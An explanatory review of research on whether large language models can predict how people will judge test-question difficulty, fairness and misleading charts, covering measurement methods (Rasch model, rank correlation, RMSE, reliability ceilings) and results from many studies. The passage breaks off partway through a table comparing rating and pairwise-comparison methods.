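# Can AI systems reliably judge what humans will find fair, hard or misleading?

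## What is being judged, and what would count as reliable?

People increasingly ask large language models (LLMs, or models), AI systems trained on large amounts of text, to predict how other people will react to something. A test developer wants to know what share of students will miss a new question. A housing office wants to know whether tenants will call its allocation of flats fair. An editor wants to know whether a chart will mislead readers even though all its numbers are accurate. Traditionally, they would test the question, allocation or chart on a sample of people, which takes time and money and, for an exam, risks leaking the question. A model answers in seconds. Accurate predictions would also help people who supervise AI systems, because they need to know where human judgment fails, but a manipulator could exploit the same knowledge.

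Such answers are not simple to check, because requests that sound alike can mean quite different things, and a model can do well on one common measure of accuracy but fail badly on another.

### Four kinds of judgment

The housing office could ask a model four different questions. If it asks whether the allocation is fair, the model gives its own verdict. If it asks what share of tenants will call the allocation fair, the model predicts what people will say. If it asks how many tenants will appeal or try to swap flats, the model predicts what people will do. If it asks whether tenants ought to accept the allocation, no tenant's reaction could confirm or refute the answer. Researchers often mix these questions up, for instance by asking a model for its own verdict and treating the reply as a forecast.

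A model's own verdict can be collected without human data, but checking whether it resembles human verdicts requires answers from people who faced the same case in the same role. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, had such answers from 150 people, each of whom had played one of four pirates sharing out ten items of treasure. They put models in the same role, with the same shares in the same order, and asked the same questions, including "Do you find your share acceptable?" This design tests whether a model's verdicts resemble people's, not whether the model can predict them. A model could judge differently from people and still predict their verdicts accurately.

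Exam research makes a similar distinction. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used models as "actors", which answer the questions themselves, and as "observers", which see the correct answer and estimate how hard students will find the question.

The way a question is framed can change a model's judgements even when the human reactions it is asked about stay the same. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used data from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite objections and mark any reply that changed their view. They took 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's view and one that had not, and showed each reply to eight models. In one condition, the model played the poster and judged whether the reply had changed "its own" view. In the other, it acted as an outside observer and predicted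 whether the poster's view would change. All eight models shifted towards "not persuaded" as observers.

Surveys can test predictions of what people will say, but testing predictions of what they will do requires records of their behaviour. Economists distinguish between stated and revealed preferences in this way, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to models. The two can differ, which is a practical problem for anyone simulating people. When models simulated individual users' privacy decisions in the *PrivacySIM* (2026) experiments, a user's stated attitude to privacy was not always the best guide to that user's behaviour. Some of the pirates were asked whether to keep their share or swap it for another pirate's, which is closer to action, but the swap was still hypothetical.

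A question's difficulty is measured by behaviour, so a student who finds it easy but answers wrongly still adds to its measured difficulty. Whether the chart is misleading depends on what readers believe after seeing it. Researchers can show the chart to one group, withhold it from another and compare how common the false belief is in each. Without the comparison group, they would blame the chart for false beliefs that readers already held.

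What people ought to conclude is a separate question. For the chart, the answer depends on the underlying figures. For the allocation, it depends on a criterion of fairness, and Han and colleagues stress that no single criterion is universally accepted. One of their pirates values the whole treasure at $236 and receives a trophy and a jacket, worth $73 to him. That is more than a quarter of the total, so the share is *proportional*. But if another pirate holds the diamond, the stone bust and the radio, worth $101 to the first pirate, the division is not *envy-free*. A survey can establish how many people would accept the trophy and the jacket, but not which criterion should apply. A model could therefore be wrong about what people think and right about fairness, or the reverse.

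### Measuring difficulty

Exams supply the best human data of the three cases and most of the measurement tools. Test developers call a question an item. The simplest measure of its difficulty is the proportion correct, the share of test-takers who answer it correctly, so a low figure means a hard item. Kolesnikova, Fedyanin and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Item Difficulty with Large Language Models as Experts*, asked models for this number in a study of primary-school mathematics: "Guess the proportion of students who solved this task correctly."

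The weakness of the proportion correct is that it depends on who took the test. Kolesnikova and colleagues drew their data from an online practice platform that gives harder tasks to stronger pupils, and on such a platform a hard task and an easy one can end up with much the same raw score. The Rasch model, a formula named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, gets round this by placing people and items on one scale:

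P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A pupil's chance of success depends only on the gap between their ability and the task's difficulty. The chance is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit higher, 88% when it is two units higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. Kolesnikova and colleagues estimated difficulties with this formula, then averaged it over the spread of ability among pupils in the relevant school year. This converted each difficulty back into the proportion of pupils expected to succeed if the whole year group attempted the task.

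Real exams often need a more elaborate formula. The one used for Brazil's national high-school exam, the ENEM, sets a minimum chance of a correct answer to allow for lucky guesses, and adds a term for how sharply an item separates strong candidates from weak ones. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) tested ten models against the official difficulties from that formula.

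### Order and level

A forecaster can know which items are harder without knowing how hard they are. Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, had students estimate what percentage of other people would know the answers to 40 trivia questions, and took the true percentages from a separate sample of 100. They distinguished *resolution*, the ability to tell easy questions from hard ones, from *calibration*, the ability to get the average level right.

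The usual measure of order is Spearman's rank correlation. It compares each item's place in the predicted ordering with its place in the real one:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between an item's two places and n is the number of items. With five items, identical orderings give 1, a complete reversal gives −1, and swapping two neighbours gives 0.9. Li and colleagues chose this measure partly because it uses only places, which let them compare exams that report difficulty on different scales. However, this also means that a model can rate every item far too easy and still get a perfect score. Kolesnikova and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own results, which rest on rank correlations alone.

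Measures of level are calculated from the errors, where each error is the prediction minus the truth. The mean absolute error is the average size of the errors. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) squares the errors, averages them and takes the square root, which gives large errors more weight. The signed bias is the average error, and it shows whether predictions tend to be too high or too low. A careful evaluation reports several of these together with a rank correlation, as *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) does for models that mark student work.

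An invented example shows why. Five items have real proportions correct between 90% and 30%, and a model predicts them as follows.

| Item | Humans correct | Model's prediction | Model's error | Error of always guessing 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | +5 | −30 |
| 2 | 75% | 92% | +17 | −15 |
| 3 | 60% | 90% | +30 | 0 |
| 4 | 45% | 88% | +43 | +15 |
| 5 | 30% | 85% | +55 | +30 |

The model ranks the items in the correct order, so its rank correlation is 1. Its squared errors add up to 6,088, which gives an RMSE of about 35 points. Guessing 60% for every item would give an RMSE of about 21. The model's predictions are 30 points too high on average, and they span only 10 points while the real scores span 60. Subtracting 30 from every prediction would correct the average but leave an RMSE of about 18, only slightly better than the constant guess. Stretching the predictions as well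 would remove nearly all the error, but working out how far to stretch them requires human scores for some of the items.

The constant guess has an unfair advantage because 60% is the true average, which somebody had to measure. But exam boards with past results usually know roughly what that average is, so the constant guess is a reasonable baseline.

The ENEM results look much like the invented ones. On a ten-point difficulty scale, always answering with the average gave an RMSE of 1.19. None of the ten models that Brant and colleagues tested, most of them from 2024 and 2025, did as well overall, even with the best instructions for each. Llama-3 came closest, at 1.40, mostly because its ratings stayed near the middle of the scale, and its rank correlation was only 0.10. Gemini-2.5-Flash ordered the items best, with a rank correlation of 0.37, but its RMSE was 1.97. All ten models rated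 the items too easy on average.

Systems trained on past items do not have that handicap, but they too have struggled to beat the constant guess. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) describes a 2024 contest on 667 retired questions from the US medical licensing exam. The winner had an RMSE of 0.299 on the exam's own scale. Guessing the average for every question scored 0.311 and would have placed 16th among the 43 entries. Xiong and colleagues used newer models to reduce the error to 0.278 on the same test items, which is still only about 11% below the constant guess.

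### The human ceiling

A correlation of 0.5 is hard to interpret until one knows how high it could have gone. People disagree with one another, and the same person may answer differently next week, so the human averages that serve as the truth contain noise of their own. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, derives the consequence from the standard assumption that each rating is a true score plus random error. *Reliability*, in this technical sense, is the share of the variation in the human averages that reflects true differences between items:

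reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

A perfect predictor would output the true scores, and its correlation with the noisy averages would be the square root of their reliability. If the reliability is 0.64, no predictor can be expected to have a correlation above 0.8.

Researchers often estimate reliability by splitting the raters at random into two halves and correlating the two sets of average ratings. They then correct the result upwards, because each half contains fewer raters than the full group. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses this method for ratings of how authentic images look.

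More raters reduce noise and raise the ceiling. For ratings of how safe a place looks to pedestrians, *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) puts the ceiling at 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. The model in that study reached a correlation of 0.26, about 35% of the ceiling for its data, so noisy ratings explain only part of the shortfall. Noise explains even less on the medical exam, where a low correlation is mostly due to the predictor, because more than 300 students answered each item and the sampling error of a proportion correct is around three percentage points.

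The agreement between two human surveys is lower than the ceiling, the highest correlation a model could reach with one of them, and people confuse the two. If a survey has a reliability of 0.64, a repeat of it would correlate with it at only about 0.64, because both contain noise. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, checked this relation by splitting the raters in four collections of speech, film and music ratings. It held closely in three of them and roughly in the noisiest. So a model that correlates at 0.7 with such a survey predicts it better than a repeat of the survey would, but is still below the ceiling.

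A single person is often an even easier standard to beat. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters judged the fluency of language learners. Their average was so stable that the ceiling for agreement with it was 0.99, while a single trained rater agreed with it at only about 0.62. A model at 0.7 would beat a single rater but still fall far short of the ceiling.

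Disagreement among people also limits how well a model can match yes-or-no judgments. If three out of four people accept the trophy and the jacket, a model that gives one fixed answer can match at most 75% of them. Han and colleagues therefore also count how often a model's most frequent answer matches the majority's, a score that can reach 100% even when people are divided.

### The standard

To count as reliable, a prediction about human judgment has to beat a trivial guess, such as the average score or the most common answer. It also has to do about as well as human experts on the same task. Expert accuracy varies widely in the studies that Kolesnikova and colleagues collect, with correlations between expert estimates and real difficulty ranging from 0 to 0.9. The human ceiling shows how much of the remaining error a better predictor could remove. A prediction that does well by all three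 measures may still be too inaccurate for a particular use. The model in the five-item example could safely arrange a worksheet from easy to hard, but a teacher who used its percentages to set a pass mark would expect a class average of 90% when the actual average would be 60%.

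## How well do models rate the difficulty of test questions?

Models are better than chance at telling hard exam questions from easy ones, but often only slightly, and they tend to rate questions as easier than students find them. In the broadest study, Li and colleagues had 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, rate the difficulty of questions from four exams with results from real students. The models saw each question with its correct answer, but no examples of questions whose difficulty was known. The table gives the rank correlations between the models' ratings and the students' results.

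| Exam | Questions | Average of 21 models | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 667 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Average of the four | | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

GPT-4.1 had the highest average. GPT-5 is newer and answered more of the questions correctly (95% against 90%), but its ratings were worse on three of the four exams. On the fourth, the medical exam, its ratings were the best of all 21 models. Li and colleagues conclude that more capable models do not reliably rate difficulty better. This holds among the strongest models, but very weak models did much worse, with the smallest Llama 2 averaging 0.04.

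The SAT, a US college admission test, labels its questions only as easy, medium or hard, but these broad labels explain little of the shortfall. If the three groups were equal in size, a model that ordered every question perfectly would still reach a correlation of about 0.94.

The more advanced models also underestimated how hard the questions were. Their ratings clustered at the easy end, while the students' results covered a wide range of difficulty.

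The models, especially the stronger ones, also agreed with one another more than with the students. This matters because averaging the ratings of many models removes only the errors they do not share. When Li and colleagues combined models one at a time, starting with the best, the correlation on SAT mathematics rose from 0.56 to 0.66 with 14 models, then fell as weaker ones were added. On the medical exam, adding models made the combined rating worse from the start.

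### Hard questions labelled easy

Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, looked more closely at which questions' difficulty models misjudge, and included newer versions of GPT. They used questions from a large college admission test of reading and writing, each officially labelled easy, medium or hard, and kept 217 for the final comparison. At its default settings, GPT-5.4 labelled only 3 of the 65 hard questions as hard, and 37 as easy. It also labelled 69 of the 75 medium questions as easy. GPT-5 labelled no questions as hard.

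Their main measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa, which compares a model's actual errors with those expected by chance:

kappa = 1 − (weighted errors observed / weighted errors expected by chance)

The weight of a disagreement is the square of the distance between the two labels, so calling a hard question easy counts four times as much as calling it medium. A perfect set of labels scores 1, and chance agreement scores 0.

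| Model, default settings | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.447 | 0.503 |
| GPT-5 | 0.198 | 0.457 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.254 | 0.481 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.197 | 0.404 |

The newer models scored far below GPT-4.1 on kappa but only somewhat below it on rank correlation. They still tended to give harder questions higher ratings, so most of their loss in agreement came from an overall shift in their ratings towards "easy".

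GPT-5 did worse when it was set to reason more before answering. Its kappa was 0.41 at the minimal setting, 0.20 at medium and 0.22 at high.

The best result in the study came from ConvBERT, a small language model that Wang and colleagues trained on about 1,000 labelled questions from the same test. Its kappa was 0.625, against 0.578 for the best LLM, GPT-4.1 with its output randomness set to zero. This gap is small, as changing that setting alone had moved GPT-4.1's kappa by 0.13. GPT-4.1 also labelled slightly more questions correctly (62% against 60%), but ConvBERT had the higher kappa because its errors were less often extreme. ConvBERT also had the advantage of training on labelled questions from this test, while GPT-4.1 was given none. An exam board with a stock of past results would still do better with ConvBERT, which costs far less to run.

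### The curse of knowledge

When people who know something underestimate how hard it is for those who don't, psychologists call it the curse of knowledge. In the first of Tullis and Feder's trivia experiments, 131 students went through the questions three times, and saw each correct answer before estimating how many untrained students would know it. Their own scores rose from 43% to 88%, while their overestimate of how many others would know the answers grew from 9 to 12 percentage points. They also became worse at telling easy questions from hard ones, with the correlation between their estimates and the real difficulties falling from 0.55 to 0.49.

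Students ranked the questions less accurately after learning the answers because they had lost a useful clue. A question that stumps one student will probably stump others, but after that student has learned the answer, it feels much like any other question. Tullis and Feder found that the common explanation, that people cannot set their own knowledge aside, did not account for the poorer ranking. As the students learned the answers, they relied less on their own experience of each question. In a later experiment with 352 people, those who did not have to answer a question before judging it also relied less on their own experience, but their rankings were no better. Rankings also got worse for questions that people saw repeatedly without ever seeing the answers, so learning was not the only cause.

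Teachers are prone to a similar error. Hellmann and Nückles (2013), in *Expert Blind Spot in Pre-Service and In-Service Mathematics Teachers*, asked 34 trainee teachers and 13 experienced ones to solve mathematics problems and then estimate how many pupils in a class of 30 would solve each one. On ordinary textbook problems, the trainees overestimated the success of real 14-year-olds by 16 percentage points. The experienced teachers overestimated it by about 6, which could be due to chance in such a small group. Experience may reduce the overestimate, although the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant either. In both groups, the estimates were much more closely related to the teachers' own sense of effort than to the pupils' results.

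Strong models can answer many questions that students find hard. Li and colleagues also had their 21 models take the exams without seeing the correct answers. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70% were answered correctly by more than 90% of the models, compared with 22% to 32% on the other three exams. There were almost no questions that students found easy and most models got wrong.

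They then treated the models as a class of students and used the Rasch model to calculate how hard each question was for machines. This machine difficulty correlated with student difficulty at only 0.13 on the medical exam and at 0.30 to 0.39 on the others. It predicted student difficulty about as well as the average model's ratings did and clearly worse than GPT-4.1's, so the better models' ratings must draw on something besides what models find hard. The ratings also had little to do with the models' own mistakes. When a model had answered one question wrongly and another correctly, it had rated the one it got wrong as harder only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For GPT-5 the figure was about 66%.

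These results, and the effect of extra reasoning on GPT-5, fit a curse of knowledge. But more knowledge does not always make ratings worse. Llama 2 often answered the questions wrong and was also the worst at rating them. On the medical exam, GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.1 at both answering and rating. In Tullis and Feder's second experiment, people too ranked questions more accurately when they had seen the answers, probably because an obscure answer is a sign of a hard question. A rater needs some knowledge to see what a question demands, but its ratings suffer when it knows so much that no question stands out as hard.

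### Telling a model to act as a weak student

As a possible remedy, Li and colleagues gave each model a short instruction to answer as a weak, average or strong student. In about two-thirds of the combinations of model and exam, the weak-student instruction changed the share of correct answers by less than one percentage point. On the medical exam, GPT-5's score fell from 94.6% to 93.9%, and GPT-4.1's rose by a point.

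Li and colleagues attribute this to the models' training, which rewards correct answers and outweighs the instruction. The role is also difficult because a model has to miss the questions that weak students miss and choose the same wrong answers. The instructions deliberately left the models to work out what a weak student is like, and they included no examples of real students' errors. The result therefore shows that a bare instruction fails, but not whether simulated classrooms with more detailed pupils would do better.

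The roles had more effect when models rated questions instead of answering them. Li and colleagues averaged each model's ratings over four conditions: no role, weak student, average student and strong student. This raised GPT-5's average correlation from 0.34 to 0.47 and GPT-4.1's from 0.44 to 0.51. They think the correlations rose because averaging removed some of the random error in each set of ratings, not because the models had successfully imitated students.

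The arithmetic supports this for GPT-4.1. Suppose that a model produces k sets of ratings, each of which correlates with real difficulty at r, and that the sets correlate with one another at c. The correlation of their average with real difficulty is then

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c))

Wang and colleagues report the roles separately for 1,338 reading and writing questions, evidently the same SAT questions that Li and colleagues used. GPT-4.1's four correlations were all between 0.47 and 0.51, so no role helped much. Averaging the four sets of ratings raised the correlation to 0.60. The formula gives this result if the sets correlated with one another at about 0.54, which is plausible for repeated ratings by one model.

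For GPT-5, the roles themselves also helped. On the same questions, its correlation was 0.38 without a role and 0.50 as either a weak or an average student. The weak-student role barely changed GPT-5's answers, but it raised the model's weighted kappa from 0.14 to 0.43 because GPT-5 now labelled some questions hard instead of calling nearly all of them easy. In the same role, GPT-4.1 became much better at identifying hard questions but worse at identifying easy ones.

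### Questions that look easy

Some questions are hard because they invite a particular mistake, and models are especially likely to underrate their difficulty. In *The “Easy Trap”*, La Hadi, Alibasa and colleagues (2026) gave 770 second-year students at an Indonesian university 32 multiple-choice arithmetic questions on material from grades 3 to 7. Four AI systems (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.2 and Microsoft Copilot) each rated the difficulty of every question five times on a scale from 1 to 100.

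The systems ranked the questions by difficulty moderately well. Their rank correlations with the students' results ranged from 0.52 for Copilot to 0.78 for Claude, depending partly on how the researchers calculated difficulty. Their worst errors were on the 11 questions about fractions.

| Question | Students correct | Common wrong answers | Average AI rating (1–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ÷ ½ | 34% | 50, 100 | 12 |
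| Estimate 12/13 + 7/8 | 38% | 19, 21 | 13 |
| 2⅗ + 1⅔ | 43% | 3⅝, 3 8/15 | 17 |
| ⅔ − ⅗ | 45% | ½, ⅕ | 15 |

The AI systems rated these questions near the bottom of the difficulty scale, even though most of the students failed them. The students' mistakes follow a pattern. Someone who believes that division always makes a number smaller will get 50 for the first question, when the answer is 200. In the second, both fractions are close to 1, so their sum is close to 2, but adding the numerators gives 19 and adding the denominators gives 21.

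La Hadi and colleagues argue that the ratings reflect when schools teach a topic and how many steps a solution takes. By that standard, dividing 100 by a half is easy, but in practice it is hard because many students learned the wrong rule and never corrected it. In most of the systems, the ratings for fractions also varied more between runs than those for the whole test. The finding comes from one topic at one university and might not hold in other subjects.

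### How accurate are human experts?

Human experts vary so much in accuracy that a model can look good or bad depending on which experts it is compared with. In the most favourable studies that Kolesnikova and colleagues review, a panel's averaged estimates had correlations with real difficulty of 0.72 to 0.87, while individual members' correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.85. In other studies, even panels with extensive training stayed below 0.50. When experts estimated how a borderline candidate would do, a common way to set a pass mark, individual correlations ran from 0.03 to 0.80. Most of these figures reflect the size of the estimates as well as their order, so they are only roughly comparable with rank correlations. GPT-4.1's average of 0.44 would be unremarkable for a single expert but poor for a good panel.

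Experts, like the models, have trouble estimating the absolute difficulty of questions. In a 1952 study from the same review, judges put questions in nearly the right order of difficulty, with rank correlations of 0.83 and 0.84, but their estimates of the percentage of people who would pass each question were significantly off.

Giving people and models the same questions to rate is more informative, but such tests have been small. On a 20-question English reading test in 2025, two human raters' difficulty ratings had rank correlations of 0.52 and 0.29 with the results of about 2,000 test-takers. The correlations for four AI systems ranged from 0.19 for DeepSeek R1 to 0.66 for Claude Sonnet 4, and all four systems predicted more correct answers than the test-takers gave. With only 20 questions, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.8, so the test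 can't show whether the best system really outperformed the better human rater.

### Gemini against three professors

*NLP Methods May Actually Be Better Than Professors at Estimating Question Difficulty* (Zotos, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim for models. It uses 112 true-or-false questions from two University of Groningen courses, one on neural networks and one on advanced machine learning. Three professors and two versions of Google's Gemini estimated what percentage of students had answered each question correctly. The professors and models all saw the correct answers and one example question with its true percentage.

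Gemini 2.5 ranked the questions by difficulty better than any of the professors. The table also shows the RMSE in percentage points and, for comparison, the constant guess.

| Estimator | Neural networks: rank correlation | RMSE | Machine learning: rank correlation | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor 1 | −0.01 | 33.6 | 0.06 | 35.7 |
| Professor 2 | −0.01 | 24.5 | 0.24 | 18.5 |
| Professor 3 | 0.21 | 18.4 | 0.22 | 19.3 |
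| Gemini 2.5, one question at a time | 0.28 | 19.2 | 0.35 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 2.5, all questions at once | 0.18 | 19.9 | 0.08 | 24.3 |
| Constant guess | none | 17.4 | none | 12.6 |

The constant guess had smaller errors than Gemini and all three professors on both exams. The comparison is somewhat rough because the constant guess was apparently scored on only a fifth of the questions. Even so, Gemini's percentages seem of little use for predicting how many students will pass.

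Gemini 2.5's lead in ranking questions by difficulty is also fragile. The professors could look through the whole exam and revise their estimates. When Gemini also received all the questions at once, it ranked them less well than the best professor on both exams. Even its better results are imprecise because the exams had so few questions. The plausible range for its ranking score is about 0.03 to 0.50 for neural networks and 0.08 to 0.56 for machine learning, and the best professor's score falls within the range on each exam.

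A lecturer who had taught the students might also have done better than these three professors, who were qualified to teach the courses but had not done so. One of them skipped 22 questions for lack of specific knowledge. The best professors and Gemini rarely predicted a score below 50%, although fewer than 40% of students answered some questions correctly. A score below 50% on a true-or-false question is worse than guessing and suggests that the question misled people, much as the fractions misled the Indonesian students.

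Zotos and colleagues obtained far higher correlations by using the uncertainty of other language models to predict difficulty. They had nine other models answer the questions, and recorded how much probability each model gave to its answer and whether the answer changed when the two options were swapped. They then trained a statistical model on past questions to predict the students' results from this uncertainty. The best version that used only uncertainty had rank correlations of 0.81 for the neural networks questions and 0.58 for the machine learning questions.

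Those figures come from very few questions. Zotos and colleagues used four-fifths of each exam for training, which left about 12 neural-network questions and 11 machine-learning questions for the test. With so few questions, the plausible range is roughly 0.4 to 0.9 for the 0.81 figure and about zero to 0.9 for the 0.58 figure. The choice of statistical model also made a large difference. Another standard method reached only 0.27 and 0.28 with the same uncertainty data. The best version's errors were about 15% smaller than those of the constant guess. The result is promising for a method that needs so few resources, but the method must be tested on several hundred new questions before anyone can say that it beats professors.

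### Comparing studies and model generations

It is tempting to line up the correlations from all these studies and see whether they rise with newer models. The arithmetic systems of late 2025 reached up to 0.78, for example, while GPT-4.1 averaged 0.44 on the four exams. But a correlation depends on the questions as well as on the model. Suppose that a model's ratings equal the true difficulties plus random error. If s is the spread of the true difficulties and e is the spread of the errors, both measured as standard deviations, the expected correlation is

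s / √(s² + e²)

If a model's errors are unrelated to the questions' difficulty and have the same spread, its ratings correlate with the true difficulty at 0.71. With the same errors, the correlation rises to 0.89 if the questions' difficulty has twice the spread, and falls to 0.45 if it has half. A test that runs from simple sums to fractions can therefore make a model look much better than a professional exam whose questions are closer in difficulty.

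Mixing questions from different levels has a similar effect. The Cambridge reading questions come from exams at four levels of English, and the higher-level exams are harder on average. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* that an overall correlation on this collection combines the ability to recognise an exam's level with the ability to rank the questions within it. They studied how well each question separates strong students from weak ones, rather than how difficult it is. After GPT-4.1 had seen four examples, its overall correlation rose from −0.14 to 0.18, but its correlation within levels fell from 0.05 to −0.01. The examples had taught it about the levels but nothing about the individual questions. Part of any model's score for difficulty on the Cambridge questions could also come from recognising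 the exam level.

The choice of questions can also make one model appear better than another. Xiong and colleagues report a correlation of 0.44 for Claude Opus 5 on 201 of the 667 medical questions, compared with GPT-5's 0.36 on the full set. With 201 questions, the plausible range for Claude Opus 5's correlation is about 0.32 to 0.55, which includes 0.36, so the difference could be due to chance.

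Only comparisons on the same questions with the same instructions can show whether newer models are better, and these give mixed results. Gemini 2.5 ranked the Groningen questions by difficulty more accurately than Gemini 2.0 when each was given one question at a time. In the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, Google's Gemma 4 had a correlation of 0.35 on medical licensing questions, against 0.08 for Gemma 3, a model of similar size. On questions from the physician assistant exam, the figures were 0.41 and 0.15. On the reading and writing questions, however, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all did worse than the older GPT-4.1.

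## Which methods predict difficulty better than asking for a rating?

Several methods often predict difficulty better than asking a model for a rating, which is the simplest approach. Researchers can have a model answer the questions in the role of many different students, ask it which of two questions is harder, or measure its confidence in its own answers. If they have real students' answers, they can also train a model to reproduce the students' mistakes. At their best, these methods are far more accurate than plain ratings, but their results vary widely between exams, and even the best predictions can't replace a proper trial with students.

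### Simulated classrooms

In a simulated classroom, a model answers each question many times, each time as a different student. *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on 631 multiple-choice mathematics questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). NAEP tests a nationally representative sample of US pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12 and publishes the share who answer each question correctly.

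The instructions gave the model one of NAEP's four skill levels and a description of what students at that level can do. Each class had 300 students: 75 Below Basic, 105 Basic, 75 Proficient and 45 Advanced. Acquaye and colleagues marked the answers and used the share of correct answers as the predicted proportion correct. They also fitted the Rasch model to the answers. The fit confirmed that groups assigned higher levels did better, but it could not improve the ranking, because Rasch difficulties put the questions in the same order as the proportions correct when every student answers every question.

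The table shows how often some of the models answered the questions correctly when not playing a student, and how well their simulated classes' results correlated with those of real pupils.

| Model | Own score | Grade 4 | Grade 8 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b | 72% | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3-8b | 81% | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93% | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4b | 93% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
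| Average of all ten models | | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Average of three top Gemma models | | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The result in the last row looks slightly better than it should because Acquaye and colleagues chose the three models after seeing how well each had done on these questions. The average of all ten models doesn't have this problem and was nearly as good in grades 4 and 8.

Google's Gemma models were among the weakest at mathematics but made the best predictions. Acquaye and colleagues think that strong models cannot convincingly imitate a struggling student's mistakes. Li and colleagues likewise found that role-play instructions failed. For example, if 80% of real students solve one question and 40% solve another, a strong model's simulated class might score 100% on the first and 99% on the second, which hardly separates the two. A weaker model makes enough mistakes for the scores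 to differ clearly.

The models also have to make their mistakes on the questions that students find hard. Llama-3-8b scored about the same in mathematics as the largest Gemma 3 model (81% against 83%), but its correlations were around 0.43, while Gemma's were all above 0.70. Qwen3-4b was much better at mathematics than Llama-3-8b and also predicted difficulty better. The ten models came from only three families, so Gemma's success may come more from how Google trained it than from its weakness at mathematics.

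Small changes to the instructions also mattered. In classes of 50, giving the simulated students a variety of first names raised Gemma-2-9b's correlations by 0.07 to 0.10, at least as much as enlarging the class to 300 did. The reason is unknown, but the names may have made the answers more varied or triggered stereotypes about which students are good at mathematics.

The simulated students were much worse at predicting which wrong answers real students would choose. Their most common wrong answer matched the real students' on only 31% to 47% of questions, depending on the model. Choosing a wrong option at random would match 33% of the time with four options and 25% with five. A simulated class might therefore show that a question is hard without revealing the misconception behind it.

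### Had the models seen the questions before?

NAEP's questions and results are public, so they could have been in the models' training data. Acquaye and colleagues argue that the models had not memorised the results, because their direct estimates of the percentage of students who would answer correctly had correlations between −0.14 and 0.14 with the actual percentages. GPT-4o's direct estimates were no better.

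This is good evidence that the models had not memorised the percentages, but they could still have seen the questions and answers, which would affect which questions they got right. The direct predictions were also surprisingly poor. Kolesnikova and colleagues made a similar request to GPT-4o and two other models and found an average rank correlation of 0.49 on primary-school mathematics. The NAEP comparison may therefore exaggerate how much a simulated classroom improves on a direct prediction.

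On 150 mathematics questions from Eedi, a British learning platform, predictions from a simulated class using Gemma-2-9b had a correlation of only 0.31 with measured difficulty, about the same as the 0.28 for a conventional model trained on other Eedi questions. The correlation could be lower than on NAEP because the questions were less familiar to Gemma, because they covered a narrower range of difficulty, or because the student results were less precise. A test on unpublished questions would help distinguish these explanations.

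### Comparing questions in pairs

To rate a question, a model has to judge both the question and the students who will take it. To say which of two questions is harder, it needs to know much less about the students. Researchers can turn many such comparisons into a scale with the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A is judged harder than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(difficulty of A − difficulty of B)))

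This is the Rasch formula with a second question in place of the student. Suppose 15 judges compare three questions. Ten say that A is harder than B, ten say that B is harder than C, and twelve say that A is harder than C. The odds are 2 to 1, 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. The gap in difficulty is the natural logarithm of the odds, which is 0.69 for 2 to 1 and 1.39 for 4 to 1. If C is set at 0, B is at 0.69 and A is at 1.39.

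Real judgments are rarely this consistent. If only nine judges had said A is harder than C, that comparison alone would put A 0.41 above C, which contradicts the other two comparisons. The model would then assign the difficulties that make all 45 judgments most likely, which are 0.37 for B and 0.73 for A.

Kolesnikova and colleagues compared this method with ratings in six areas of Dutch primary-school mathematics. In each area they took 60 tasks from across the range of difficulty and had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B compare all 1,770 pairs. The models saw each pair in a separate conversation, in random order and without the correct answers. The table shows rank correlations with the pupils' results, averaged over the three models.

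| Area | Plain rating | Refined rating | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.426 | 0.740 | 0.835 |
| Subtraction | 0.582 | 0.840 | 0.845 |
| Multiplication | 0.482 | 0.580 | 0.678 |
| Division | 0.625 | 0.738 | 0.764 |
| Order of operations | 0.551 | 0.632 | 0.641 |
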